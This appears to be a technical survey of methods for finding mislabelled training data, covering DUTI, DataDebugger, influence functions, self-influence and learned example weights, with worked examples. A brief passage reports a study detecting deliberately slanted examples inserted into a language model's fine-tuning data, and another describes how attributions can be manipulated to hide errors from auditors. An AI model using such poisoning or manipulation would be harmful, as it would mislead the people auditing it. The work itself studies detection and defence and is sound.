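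In the regression test, the labels followed a noisy sine curve, and Zhang and colleagues turned its second peak upside down. They placed the three trusted items near one side of that peak. DUTI's top 25 flags included errors across the whole peak, whereas the influence function and the nearest-neighbour method found only those near the trusted items and missed half. DUTI's suggested labels also closely followed the original curve. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the self-consistency term, which favours labels that a smooth model can fit.

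### What counted as an error

The loan and income tests show that DUTI can find disagreements with a reference classifier, which are not necessarily label errors. The classifier also makes mistakes, and each one it makes on the training set counts as a label error. Half of the loan applicants in the training set were over 25, like the applicants the classifier was trained on, so a disagreement about one of them is hardly evidence of bias against the young. The paper reports 96 errors in total but does not break them down by age.

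The income labels record whether a person earned at least 50,000 dollars a year, so the test can also count correct labels as errors. Suppose a woman earned less, but a classifier trained on men predicts that she earned more. The test counts her label as an error, but an expert who checked her pay would leave it unchanged, because the label is accurate even if the gap may reflect unfair pay.

The trusted labels in both tests also came from the reference classifier. DUTI therefore had 40 samples labelled by the same rule that defined the errors, and a classifier could represent that rule. Labels from human experts are unlikely to follow a rule so regularly.

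The digits are better evidence because their true labels were known independently. But that experiment had 40% as many trusted items as training examples, and Zhang and colleagues designed DUTI for cases with far fewer trusted items. With 16 clean images per digit, an ordinary classifier trained only on the trusted items might have found many of the errors. The paper doesn't include this comparison. The closest it has is the nearest-neighbour method, which is in effect a very simple classifier that copies the label of the closest trusted item.

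All the experiments also gave the trusted items a confidence of 100. DUTI averages the loss over the trusted items and the training examples separately, so the weight of a single trusted item is its confidence divided by the number of trusted items. In the loan test, this weight was 100/40, while each training example had a weight of 1/340 in the self-consistency term, a ratio of 850 to 1. The ratio was 250 to 1 for the digits and about 3,300 to 1 for the sine curve. Such weights make sense if the trusted labels are certainly right, but they would let one mistaken trusted label cause many false flags.

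### When DUTI flags correct labels

DUTI treats a wrong prediction for a trusted item as a sign of wrong training labels, but a model can fail for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues show three cases in which every label that DUTI flagged was correct.

**The model is too simple.** Suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2$, and the training examples at $x = -1, 0, 1$ have the correct labels 1, 0 and 1. The learner can fit only straight lines, so it predicts 2/3 everywhere. This contradicts a trusted item at $x = 0$ with label 0. No straight line through that point can equal 1 at both $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, so any relabelling that satisfies DUTI's ideal problem must change at least one correct label.

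**The trusted items lie where there is little training data.** The model has to extrapolate there and may be wrong even if all the training labels are right. In the hiring example, this could happen if nearly all the records were for pure-bloods and both trusted students were muggle-borns. DUTI would then change labels on the pure-bloods' records to correct the model's predictions for muggle-borns, even though those records contain little information about muggle-borns.

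**The model fits noise.** Near the boundary between two classes, both outcomes may be almost equally likely. A very flexible model with too little regularisation bends its boundary around individual examples, leaving some trusted items on the wrong side. DUTI then flags the examples that caused the bend, although they are ordinary outcomes of a noisy process.

Zhang and colleagues advise looking for one of these causes if an expert checks the flagged labels and finds none of them wrong, though by then the expert has spent time checking.

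A small relabelling that corrects a prediction is weak evidence that the labels are wrong, because such a relabelling often exists even when they are right. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* estimated how many labels would have to change to flip a single prediction of a logistic regression model. With no errors added to the training data, the average was 67 out of 21,120 loan records and 49 out of 9,632 posts in a hate-speech dataset.

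The same paper then flipped 30% of the training labels and searched for the smallest relabelling that would flip each wrong prediction. In the loan data, the average set contained 11.6 wrong labels and 22.9 correct ones, so about 34% were wrong, hardly more than the 30% expected in a random sample. The flags were much more accurate in the hate-speech data, where the average set contained 55.8 wrong labels and 8.2 correct ones, or about 87% wrong. Unlike DUTI, this method considers one prediction at a time and has no self-consistency term, so DUTI might avoid some of these false flags.

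Trusted items can also fail to help when the classifier already judges them correctly, as the biased hiring classifier did with the two pure-blood students. DUTI will still flag as many labels as the inspection budget allows, but most of the flags will come from its self-consistency term, which works much like an outlier test. If the Ministry had hired one or two well-educated muggle-borns, DUTI could flag their labels as outliers even though they were correct.

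### Why the search is limited to a few thousand examples

DUTI must retrain the model at every optimiser step for each penalty value, because each gradient is valid only for the current labels. For example, a search with eight penalty values and 50 steps for each would need 400 training runs.

Each run also requires much more computation as the dataset grows. A kernel method compares every training example with every other, so ten times as many examples means 100 times as many comparisons. The Hessian grows too, and for 10,000 images in 10 classes, *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data* estimates that inverting it would take more than 100 hours.

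### A faster solver and help with choosing trusted items

DataDebugger, the visual tool introduced in that paper, replaces the kernel classifier with a linear one, so the number of parameters depends on the number of input features and classes rather than the number of examples. The tool also compresses the input into fewer features. For images, the features come from a neural network that has already learned to recognise objects, so a linear classifier can still separate many classes. If the features are poor, though, the model may be too simple and cause the false flags described above.

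The solver changes many labels at once. It uses the gradient to estimate how much relabelling each training example would reduce the objective, sorts the examples by that estimate, and divides the list into 30 groups. It then tries each boundary between groups as a cut-off, changing all the labels above it, and keeps the cut-off with the lowest loss. A run with more than 10,000 examples takes several minutes.

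The researchers tested the solver on 10,000 handwritten digits with 300 trusted items, again using blurred images to create the errors:

| Initial error rate | Labels changed | Changed to the right digit | Share right | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 875 | 573 | 65% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 1,749 | 1,389 | 79% | 7.7% |
| 30% | 2,836 | 2,326 | 82% | 8.7% |
| 40% | 3,914 | 3,132 | 80% | 10.7% |

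The labels improved overall in every case, but many individual changes were wrong. At an initial error rate of 10%, 302 changes gave the wrong digit. The remaining error rate implies that about 110 of these overwrote a correct label and the rest replaced one wrong digit with another. A person should check the changes if individual labels matter.

DataDebugger also helps the user choose the trusted items. It displays the training examples on a map, with similar examples close together and a colour for each label. When there are too many to show, it favours examples whose neighbours have different labels. The user can zoom in, check some examples, add them to the trusted items, run the solver and see what has changed.

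A machine learning expert tried this on 37,497 pictures of clothing. The labels came from sellers' descriptions, and 38% were wrong. The first round used 100 trusted items that the tool had suggested. It changed 7,961 labels and raised the share of correct ones from 61.7% to 69.1%. That is a net gain of about 2,800 correct labels, so at most about two-thirds of the changes were right.

The map helped the expert find some of the mistakes. The solver had changed the labels of a cluster of jackets to "down coat". When he zoomed in, he saw that the cluster contained no trusted items, so he added some and ran the solver again. He also noticed a group of "vests" far from the main group, and all the ones he checked were down coats. Because the labels in this group agreed with one another, comparing each item with its immediate neighbours wouldn't have exposed the error.

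After four rounds and 306 trusted items, 75.0% of the labels were correct. When the tool chose the same number of items automatically and the expert only checked their labels, 72.4% were correct. In a separate test, 600 automatically chosen items gave 74.6%. Many fewer trusted items may therefore be needed if they are chosen carefully, although only one expert took part.

### Guarantees for linear regression

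Zhang, Zhu and Loh prove that their method finds every error and flags no correct label, assuming that each training label is a linear function of the features plus random noise, and that some labels also contain an error. They also assume that the trusted labels follow the same function, with no errors and no more noise than the training labels. The errors may follow any pattern, including one designed by an adversary, as long as they meet the conditions in the previous section.

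Those conditions can be hard to meet. One is that the wrong labels must not distort the residuals of the correct ones beyond a fixed limit. Zhang, Zhu and Loh measured this distortion and found that in simulated data it stayed within the limit with up to about 15% errors. In a power-plant dataset with four features it did so up to around 20–25%, but in a dataset of songs with 90 features only up to about 5%. The automatic choice of penalty also requires the number of training examples to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of features. The proof also limits how large the errors can be, and the limit is stricter when there are more of them.

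Trusted items made a moderate difference in the experiments. One simulation had 500 training examples, 90 features, 50 errors and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without trusted items, the method reliably found exactly the right labels once the smallest error exceeded about 2.9. With 100 trusted items, this threshold fell to about 2.4. But when the penalty was chosen automatically, success rates were similar with and without trusted items.

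Another simulation compared the method with simpler alternatives on 2,000 examples, 200 of them with wrong labels. When the errors were random, ranking the examples by their residuals from an ordinary least-squares fit found them perfectly, and the new method did slightly worse. When the wrong labels followed a different linear rule, least squares did worse than the methods designed to resist errors. The added complexity therefore helped with systematic errors but wasn't needed for random ones of this size.

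Zhang, Zhu and Loh also studied which training examples an expert should check. They assume an adversary who knows which items are trusted and then corrupts up to $t$ other labels. A choice of trusted items is safe if it meets the previous section's condition on shifts in the model, and an optimisation program can test whether it does.

In experiments on a small concrete dataset with seven features, this strategy beat checking the examples with the most unusual features, a common rule in statistics, and did better overall than checking random ones. Its guarantee applies only to data without noise, although it also worked well in tests with added noise. The main obstacle is computation, because the implementation tried every possible set of trusted items. With 100 training examples and five to check, there are about 75 million sets.

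### Few direct successors

Few later methods appear to build directly on DUTI. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* treats finding the smallest set of training labels to change as a new problem and does not cite DUTI. Zhang, Zhu and Loh left extending their guarantees to classification and nonlinear models for future work.

Two DataDebugger researchers later worked on Reweighter, a tool that weights training examples instead of relabelling them. *Interactive Reweighting for Mitigating Label Quality Issues* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that DataDebugger needs the exact label of every trusted item, which can require an expert to compare similar examples. DataDebugger also doesn't address other problems, such as classes with very few examples. Reweighter bases each training example's weight on its effect on a small set of checked examples. Users can help by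 marking a training label as right or wrong, without naming the correct class.

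## Influence functions as a substitute for retraining

DUTI can need hundreds of training runs. An influence function instead uses a single trained model to estimate how that model would change if one training example changed. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study outliers. Koh and Liang applied it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), with algorithms that need only first and second derivatives of the loss.

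Two kinds of influence can be used to look for label errors, and they can rank the same examples very differently. Weight influence is the estimated change in loss on the trusted items when one training example counts slightly more, and label influence is the estimated change when that example's label changes slightly.

### Changing the weight of an example

Each training example normally has a weight of $1/n$ in the average loss. The derivation, which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out for a learner without a regulariser, gives example $j$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

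$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[ L(\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell_j(\theta) \big]$$

Here $\ell_j(\theta)$ is short for the loss on example $j$. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes the example, and $\epsilon = 1/n$ counts it twice. Training ends where the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta(\epsilon)) + \lambda\nabla\Omega(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell_j(\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

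This must remain true as $\epsilon$ changes, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero. At $\epsilon = 0$, the first two terms contribute the Hessian $H$ times the rate at which the parameters move, and the third contributes $\nabla\ell_j$:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell_j = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j$$

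The chain rule then gives the weight influence $W_j$ on the trusted loss $T$:

$$W_j = -\nabla T^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_j$$

If $W_j$ is positive, giving the example more weight would raise the trusted loss, so the example is harmful and its label is suspect. Multiplying $W_j$ by $-1/n$ estimates the effect of removing the example.

The calculation takes little compute once the model is trained. A program solves one linear system for all the trusted items together, $v = H^{-1}\nabla T$, and then takes the dot product of $-v$ with the gradient of each training example.

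### Changing a label

Now keep the weights fixed and change the label $y_j$ by a small amount. This alters the gradient of the training objective by $1/n$ times the derivative of $\nabla\ell_j$ with respect to the label. The same argument gives the label influence:

$$B_j = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla T^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial \nabla\ell_j}{\partial y_j}$$

This is the first term of DUTI's gradient, $J^\top\nabla_\theta T$, at the original labels. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, column $j$ of $J$ is $-H^{-1}\,\partial g/\partial\delta_j$, and $\partial g/\partial\delta_j$ is $1/n$ times the derivative of $\nabla\ell_j$ with respect to the label. The dot product of column $j$ with $\nabla_\theta T$ is $B_j$.

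Unlike DUTI, label influence uses only this first slope and has no self-consistency terms, so it cannot spread a correction from one example to the next. This may be why the influence baseline found only the errors near the trusted items in DUTI's sine-curve test.

A class label cannot change by a small amount, but a program can estimate the effect of replacing class $y_j$ with another class $y'$. Relabelling amounts to removing the old example and adding a new one with the same input, so the estimate is the difference between two weight influences, divided by $n$:

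$$B_j(y') = \frac{W(x_j, y') - W(x_j, y_j)}{n}$$

In logistic regression with classes 0 and 1, the gradient of the loss is $(p - y)\,x$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1, $y$ is the label and $x$ is the input. Changing the label from 0 to 1 changes this gradient by $-x$, whatever $p$ is, so label influence doesn't depend on how badly the model fits the label. Weight influence does depend on the fit, because it is computed from the gradient itself. If two examples have the label 0 and similar inputs, but the model gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the first has a gradient about nine times as large.

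### Both influences in the three-point example

In the three-point dataset, the learner fits $y = \theta x$. The gradient of the loss on an example is $-2x$ times its residual (the label minus the prediction), so weight influence is proportional to $x$ times the residual. The derivative of that gradient with respect to the label is $-2x$, so label influence is proportional to $x$ alone.

| | First example | Second example | Third example |
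|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels 1, 2, −3 (third wrong)** | | | |
| $x$ × residual | 1.29 | 5.14 | −6.43 |
| Weight influence | −2.83 | −11.34 | **14.17** |
| Label influence | −0.73 | −1.47 | −2.20 |
| **Labels −1, 2, 3 (first wrong)** | | | |
| $x$ × residual | −1.86 | 0.57 | 1.29 |
| Weight influence | **0.45** | −0.14 | −0.31 |
| Label influence | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.24 |

Label influence again ranks the third example highest in both cases. Weight influence identifies the mislabelled example in both. It is positive only for that example, because the fitted $\theta$ is too low and only the wrong label lowers it.

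Weight influence is less reliable as a measure of how much the model would change. If the first label is wrong and the learner drops that example, the formula predicts that $\theta$ will rise by 0.13, and retraining raises it by 0.14. If the third label is wrong, the formula predicts a rise of 0.46, but retraining raises $\theta$ by 1.29. The third example supplies 9/14 of the curvature in the objective, so $\theta$ moves much further once it is removed. The formula underestimates this change because it still uses the Hessian from before the removal.

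For squared loss and a linear model, label influence predicts the new $\theta$ exactly, because the labels do not affect the Hessian. So in this example label influence gives the correct effect of repairing a label, but it can't identify which label to repair. Weight influence identifies that label, though it can misjudge the effect of removing the data point.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

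The Hessian of ResNet18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, has about 120 trillion entries, far too many to store or invert.

The Hessian's inverse may not exist. People often stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, and the loss can curve downwards in some directions. Zhu and Cangelosi recommend replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters and so never has negative curvature. Adding a small constant to the diagonal, known as damping, then makes the matrix invertible. Damping also shrinks the estimated effects in flat directions, where the parameters would otherwise move furthest.

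Conjugate gradients is a standard method for solving linear systems without building the matrix. Each step needs only the product of the matrix and one vector, which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. The search directions keep later steps from undoing the progress of earlier ones. Zhu and Cangelosi note that the method normally uses the full dataset, which makes each step computationally intensive.

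LiSSA, another iterative method, uses small random batches instead. For a single curvature $h$, it relies on the series

$$\frac{1}{h} = \alpha\big[1 + (1 - \alpha h) + (1 - \alpha h)^2 + \dots\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. In the three-point example, $h = 28/3$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, three terms give 0.091 and ten give 0.107, which is correct to three decimal places. But for a curvature of 0.01 and the same $\alpha$, 1,000 terms recover only 39% of the answer. Networks have both steep and flat directions, so LiSSA typically needs hundreds or thousands of steps.

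DataInf, which Kwon, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids iteration. The inverse of each example's matrix has a simple formula, so DataInf averages these inverses instead of inverting the average matrix. The two results differ. For example, the inverse of the average of 1 and 4 is 0.4, but the average of their inverses is 0.625. Researchers use DataInf mainly for large models fine-tuned by training a small set of added parameters.

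Kronecker-factored methods approximate the curvature matrix one layer at a time, ignoring interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. The methods treat the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs as unrelated, which lets them replace the full matrix with two matrices of a million entries each, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects the estimated curvature along each direction. Grosse and colleagues used it in 2023 to compute influence for language models with billions of parameters.

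Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA in large models. Their proof assumes that the approximation has exactly the right directions and that only the curvatures are wrong, so it leaves out any error in the directions.

Gradient similarity drops the Hessian. A simple version of TracIn, the best-known method of this kind, takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test item's gradient. In a model with one parameter, dropping the Hessian doesn't change the ranking, because the Hessian is a single number. In larger models, it can overrate examples whose gradients point in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrains the parameters.

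*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) points out that the more elaborate methods are inexact too. These methods approximate the true curvature and compute gradients before the model has fully converged, and some lose information by compressing the gradients. Li and colleagues also found that, in an image-generating model, the quality of the scores varied greatly depending on which layers supplied the gradients. Many implementations use only the last layer to save time.

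### Self-influence

Self-influence is the estimated effect of a training example on its own loss, and it needs no trusted items:

$$S_j = \nabla\ell_j^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_j$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the estimated rise in the example's loss if the learner trained without it. Removing a correctly labelled example usually changes little, because the model can predict its label from the other examples. If a wrong label contradicts similar examples, the model relies on that example itself to fit the label, so removing it raises its loss sharply. In the three-point example, self-influence is highest for the wrong label in both cases.

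Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by self-influence and inspected the top 20. They judged 16 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. An ambiguous digit may still have the right label, so fewer than 16 of these images may be mislabelled.

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) randomly mislabelled 20% of MNIST and used self-influence to search for the errors. Its method found on average 3.83% more of the errors than influence functions, but only 0.05% more than TracIn, so dropping the Hessian, as TracIn does, did no harm in this test.

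Self-influence can miss systematic errors because the wrong labels together shift the model's predictions towards them. Suppose five examples with the input 1 should all have the label 0, but three have the label 1. A model $y = \theta x$ fitted to these examples predicts 0.6 for all five, which is closer to the wrong label. The self-influence is 0.32 for each wrong label and 0.72 for each correct one, so a reviewer who follows the ranking would inspect the correct labels first. A trusted item with the input 1 and label 0 reverses the ranking, because the weight influence is then +0.48 for each wrong label and −0.72 for each correct one.

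Experiments with a related kind of bias suggest that self-influence can perform poorly even at finding exceptions to a pattern. In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) studied datasets in which most examples of a class share an irrelevant feature, such as seagulls that mostly appear against the sea. The exceptions, such as a seagull in a desert, are correctly labelled. When they used self-influence to flag as many examples as there were exceptions, its precision was mostly below 25%. By the end of training, the model had learned enough about seagulls to recognise the exceptions too.

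Jung and colleagues improved the precision by computing self-influence after only five passes through the data, when the model relied more heavily on the irrelevant feature. This helps if the goal is to find the exceptions. In the hiring records, though, the exceptions would be the few well-educated muggle-borns whom the Ministry hired, and their labels are correct.

### Finding systematic errors with trusted test items

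In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested whether weight influence can detect systematic labelling errors. They took only the 4s and 9s from MNIST and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. After training a small network, they averaged each training example's influence over the test digits the network got wrong. They approximated the Hessian by its diagonal, which ignores all interactions between parameters.

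At one threshold, the method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and 0.40% of the correct ones. That is about 1,070 wrong labels and 42 correct ones, a precision of about 96%. The enrichment is about 9.5, close to the maximum of 9.9 for this dataset.

These conditions were favourable. Four-fifths of the 9s still had the right label, and about 2,000 labelled test digits were used to find the network's mistakes, many more than the few dozen items an expert might check. The threshold was chosen from a plot that already showed which labels were wrong, but a user would have to choose it without that information.

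The results were weaker on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues took scans that showed fluid around the lungs and relabelled 20% of them as showing none. They trained ResNet18 and calculated the Hessian for its last layer only. Wrong labels tended to score higher, but many correct labels also had high scores.

For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training examples had wrong labels. Jørgensen and colleagues consider this better than chance. But even if a fifth of all training labels were wrong, ten random examples would include at least three wrong labels about a third of the time. The actual share of wrong labels was lower because only positive labels were changed. Some of the other harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts, so a high score may indicate an unusual image rather than a wrong label.

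### Relabelling guided by influence

Estimates of label influence can help correct suspect labels as well as flag them. In *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (2022), Kong, Shen and Huang estimated the effect of changing training labels and used the estimates to relabel noisy examples instead of discarding them. Models trained on the relabelled data performed better on test data.

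*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* uses a similar estimate to look for the smallest set of training labels that would reverse one prediction if flipped. For each training label, the method estimates how much flipping it would change the predicted probability for the test item. It sorts the labels by this estimate and adds up the changes, largest first, until the total is large enough to move the prediction across the decision threshold. If the total never gets that large, the search returns nothing. On a laptop, a search takes 19 to 300 milliseconds per test item.

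Retraining shows how far the influence estimates can be trusted. The paper used logistic regression, which suits influence functions well because its loss is convex. The search found a set of training examples to relabel for nearly every test item in the film-review, hate-speech and tweet datasets, but for only 61% of the loans and about 77% of the student essays. Relabelling those examples and retraining flipped the prediction for 87% of the sets in the hate-speech data, but for only about half in the essay data.

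An experiment with deliberately biased labels shows that the choice of test items matters. Loan applicants were randomly given tag X (40%) or tag Y (60%). Then 90% of the reliable borrowers with tag X were relabelled as defaulters, which made about 18% of all training labels wrong. On average, these wrong labels made up 60% of the sets found for misclassified test items with tag X. For misclassified items with tag Y, the share was 23%, not much above the 18% expected in a random sample.

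The paper's test with 30% of the labels flipped also compared relabelling with removal. The table gives the sets' average size and share of wrong labels, using the better of two removal methods.

| Dataset | Removal: set size | Removal: share wrong | Relabelling: set size | Relabelling: share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 72.6 | 63% | 34.5 | 34% |
| Film reviews | 3.9 | 46% | 2.1 | 38% |
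| Hate speech | 125.2 | 83% | 64.0 | 87% |

The paper presents the smaller relabelling sets as an advantage because they take less time to inspect, but in two of the three datasets a larger share of the removal set was mislabelled. For the loans, the enrichment was 2.1 for removal and 1.1 for relabelling. A possible reason, based on the three-point example, is that the estimated effect of removing an example depends on its residual, whereas the effect of flipping its label does not. Flipping also moves the model further than removal, so reversing a prediction takes fewer examples, whether or not their labels are wrong.

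### Accuracy in deep networks

In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi argued in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that influence estimates often differ from the results of retraining a network without the training example. The theory assumes a single minimum, but a network can have many, and retraining may reach a different one.

Bae and colleagues examined this disagreement in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). Zhu and Cangelosi cite their work for the claim that influence scores can still match a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the trained network would respond to a change in one example if it had to stay close to its current parameters and predictions. So the scores may describe the existing network well even when they don't predict the result of retraining. This makes them useful for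 tracing an error in an existing model, but less useful for deciding which labels to change before retraining.

Zhu and Cangelosi measured how well influence scores predict the results of retraining. They trained models on 100 random halves of a dataset and recorded each model's output for a test item. For each half, they also added up the influence scores of its examples to predict that output. They compared the order of the actual and predicted outputs using a correlation, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.50 for a small network on MNIST and 0.43 for a much larger network on photographs of food.

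These correlations are moderate, though random variation between training runs also lowers them. To find label errors, the scores only need to rank wrong labels above correct ones, and they may do this even when they predict the results of retraining imprecisely. The MNIST results of Jørgensen and colleagues support this, but their X-ray results are a reason to test the ranking again for each new model and dataset.

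### Groups of examples

Systematic errors come in groups, but an influence score estimates the effect of changing one example. In the case with five examples, the formula predicts that removing any one of the three mislabelled examples will lower $\theta$ by 0.08, for a total of 0.24. Retraining without all three lowers $\theta$ from 0.6 to 0, so the sum is only 40% of the true effect.

Part of the problem is that the wrong labels reinforce one another. If three related examples are mislabelled, removing one leaves two that still push the model towards the same error, while removing all three leaves only correct labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the combined effect of related examples is generally at least as large as the sum of their individual effects, and sometimes much larger.

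An underestimate need not distort the ranking if it affects all the wrong labels equally. In the five-example case, all three wrong labels still have positive scores and both correct labels have negative ones. But a large group of systematic errors could rank below a few isolated errors that each have a larger effect. One remedy is to correct the confirmed errors in batches, retraining and recalculating the scores after each batch. This requires more training runs, though far fewer than a full DUTI search.

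### Variation between training runs

The same example can get a high influence score in one training run and a low one in another. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. The first image had a high score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions and TracIn both selected noticeably different examples when the order of the data changed.

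Averaging over several runs makes the scores more stable but can hide how much an example's effect varies between runs. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the rest, so the average gain is the same. A developer who trains only once is more likely to benefit from removing the first example, but one who trains many times and keeps the best model may gain more from removing the second.

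Panda and colleagues' method, f-INE, compares whole distributions instead of averages. At many points during training, it measures how closely the gradient of the test item matches the gradients of two random batches, one with the training example and one without it. The score reflects how easily a statistical test could tell the two sets of measurements apart. All the measurements come from one training run, and the computation required grows at the same rate as TracIn's.

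One test of f-INE used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data included 50 added instructions with negatively slanted answers about Joe Biden, and each method ranked all the data by influence on ten test questions about him. The top fifth of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the slanted examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. The enrichment over random selection was therefore about 3 for f-INE and 2.2 for LESS. The scores from f-INE also varied less across three training runs.

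Another option is to flag only the examples that rank highly in every run. Jung and colleagues trained three models from different random starting points and kept the examples that all three selected, which improved precision by about 16% on average. However, this can miss real errors that only one or two runs detect.

### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who controls training can also change the influence scores on purpose. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) trained altered models that were almost as accurate as the originals but gave chosen training examples much higher influence. They used linear classifiers on features from an existing image network. While losing at most three percentage points of accuracy, they moved 64% to 88% of the chosen examples to the very top of the ranking, depending on the dataset. The highest success rate, 94%,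 came with a larger loss of accuracy.

Yadav and colleagues also prove that the scores of some examples cannot be manipulated this way, whatever model the attacker trains. Their experiments moved examples up the ranking, whereas someone hiding wrong labels would try to move the mislabelled examples down. The risk matters most when the organisation under audit also supplies the model, as the Ministry might for its hiring records. The attack leaves the training data unchanged, so an auditor can avoid it by training a separate model on the same data and computing the scores from that model.

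## Learning a weight for each training example

An influence score estimates how a small change to one example would affect a model that is already trained. Another approach multiplies each training example's loss by an adjustable weight and searches for the weights that give the trained model the lowest loss on the trusted items. Examples with wrong labels should end up with weights near zero.

This is again a bilevel problem:

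$$\min_{w \geq 0} \ T(\theta(w)), \qquad \theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \big[ w_1\ell_1(\theta) + \dots + w_n\ell_n(\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta) \big]$$

The weights $w_i$ usually have to add up to 1. They cannot be negative, because training would then increase the loss on the negatively weighted examples and become unstable.

Unlike DUTI's objective, this one has no penalty for departing from the original data and no self-consistency term, so the weights depend only on the trusted loss. In the three-point dataset with labels −1, 2 and 3, the model reaches $\theta = 1$ only if the mislabelled first example has zero weight. The other two can share the weight in any proportion, so many weightings are equally good, including one that puts all the weight on a single correct example.

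### Three ways to compute the gradient

To improve the weights step by step, a program needs to know how the trusted loss responds to each of them. Implicit differentiation, which DUTI also uses, gives

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial w_i} = -\nabla T^\top H_w^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

where $H_w$ is the Hessian of the weighted training objective. With equal weights this is the weight influence from the previous section, so an influence ranking is the first step of the search. Later steps recompute it after the suspect examples have lost weight. This helps with groups of errors. In the earlier case of five examples, three of them wrongly labelled 1, the search lowers the trusted loss until all three wrong labels have zero weight. But each step requires a fully trained model and the solution of a linear system.

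The second method, called unrolling, differentiates through the training steps themselves. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, and the effect of a weight accumulates along the way:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dw_i} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dw_i} - \alpha\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the Hessian of the weighted objective at step $t$. The first term carries forward the weight's effect from earlier steps, and the second adds its effect on the current step. No step requires an inverse, and training need not reach a minimum. However, a program normally has to store the parameters from every step, and Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) note in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* that unrolling only a few steps to save memory biases the gradient. In the three-point example, unrolling from the trained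 solution with $\alpha = 0.05$ recovers 47% of a weight's full effect after one step and 85% after three. In a network the shortfall is larger in flat directions, so unrolling only a few steps can change the ranking of the examples.

The third method looks ahead only a single step. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, set the weights anew for each small batch of training data:

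1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of trusted items.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each training example and the gradient of the trusted loss.
3. Take the dot product of each training gradient with the trusted gradient, and replace negative values with zero.
4. Divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Update the model using the weighted batch.

A positive dot product means that a small step to reduce the loss on the training example would also reduce the trusted loss. TracIn uses the same gradient similarity, but after training instead of during it. Automatic differentiation computes all the dot products together, and training takes about three times as long as usual.

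Applied to the three-point dataset at the original solution, $\theta = 0.857$, the rule gives:

| | First example (−1, wrong) | Second example (2) | Third example (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of its loss | 3.71 | −1.14 | −2.57 |
| Product with the trusted gradient, −1.14 | −4.24 | 1.31 | 2.94 |
| Weight | 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Retraining with these weights gives $\theta = 1$, because the second and third examples both lie on the correct line.

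### What a low weight means

A zero weight in one batch is weak evidence of a label error. Suppose the three labels are 1.1, 2 and 2.9, with only ordinary noise. The fitted $\theta$ is 0.986, slightly too low for the trusted item. The third example pulls $\theta$ lower, so the rule gives that example a weight of zero and the others 0.67 and 0.33. Retraining with these weights would raise $\theta$ to 1.033 and more than double the error on the trusted item.

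In normal use, the model takes only a small step before the rule computes new weights. Once $\theta$ is too high, the trusted gradient changes sign and the third example regains its weight. To flag errors, someone would therefore have to record each example's weights over many batches and average them. Ren and colleagues wanted an accurate model, so they did not need to keep the weights.

An example can also get little weight because it resembles none of the trusted items. Ren and colleagues show that in a simple network the dot product is a sum over layers. Each layer contributes the similarity of the two examples' inputs to that layer, multiplied by the similarity of their gradients at its output. If the inputs have nothing in common, the dot product is close to zero whether the label is right or wrong. In the hiring example, if all the trusted items came from one group, the other group's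 records could get little weight.

Lowering an example's weight doesn't correct its label, so weighting works only if the training set contains some correctly labelled examples of the relevant kind. If all five examples in the earlier case were wrongly labelled 1, the model would predict 1 under any weighting, but relabelling could bring the prediction down to 0.

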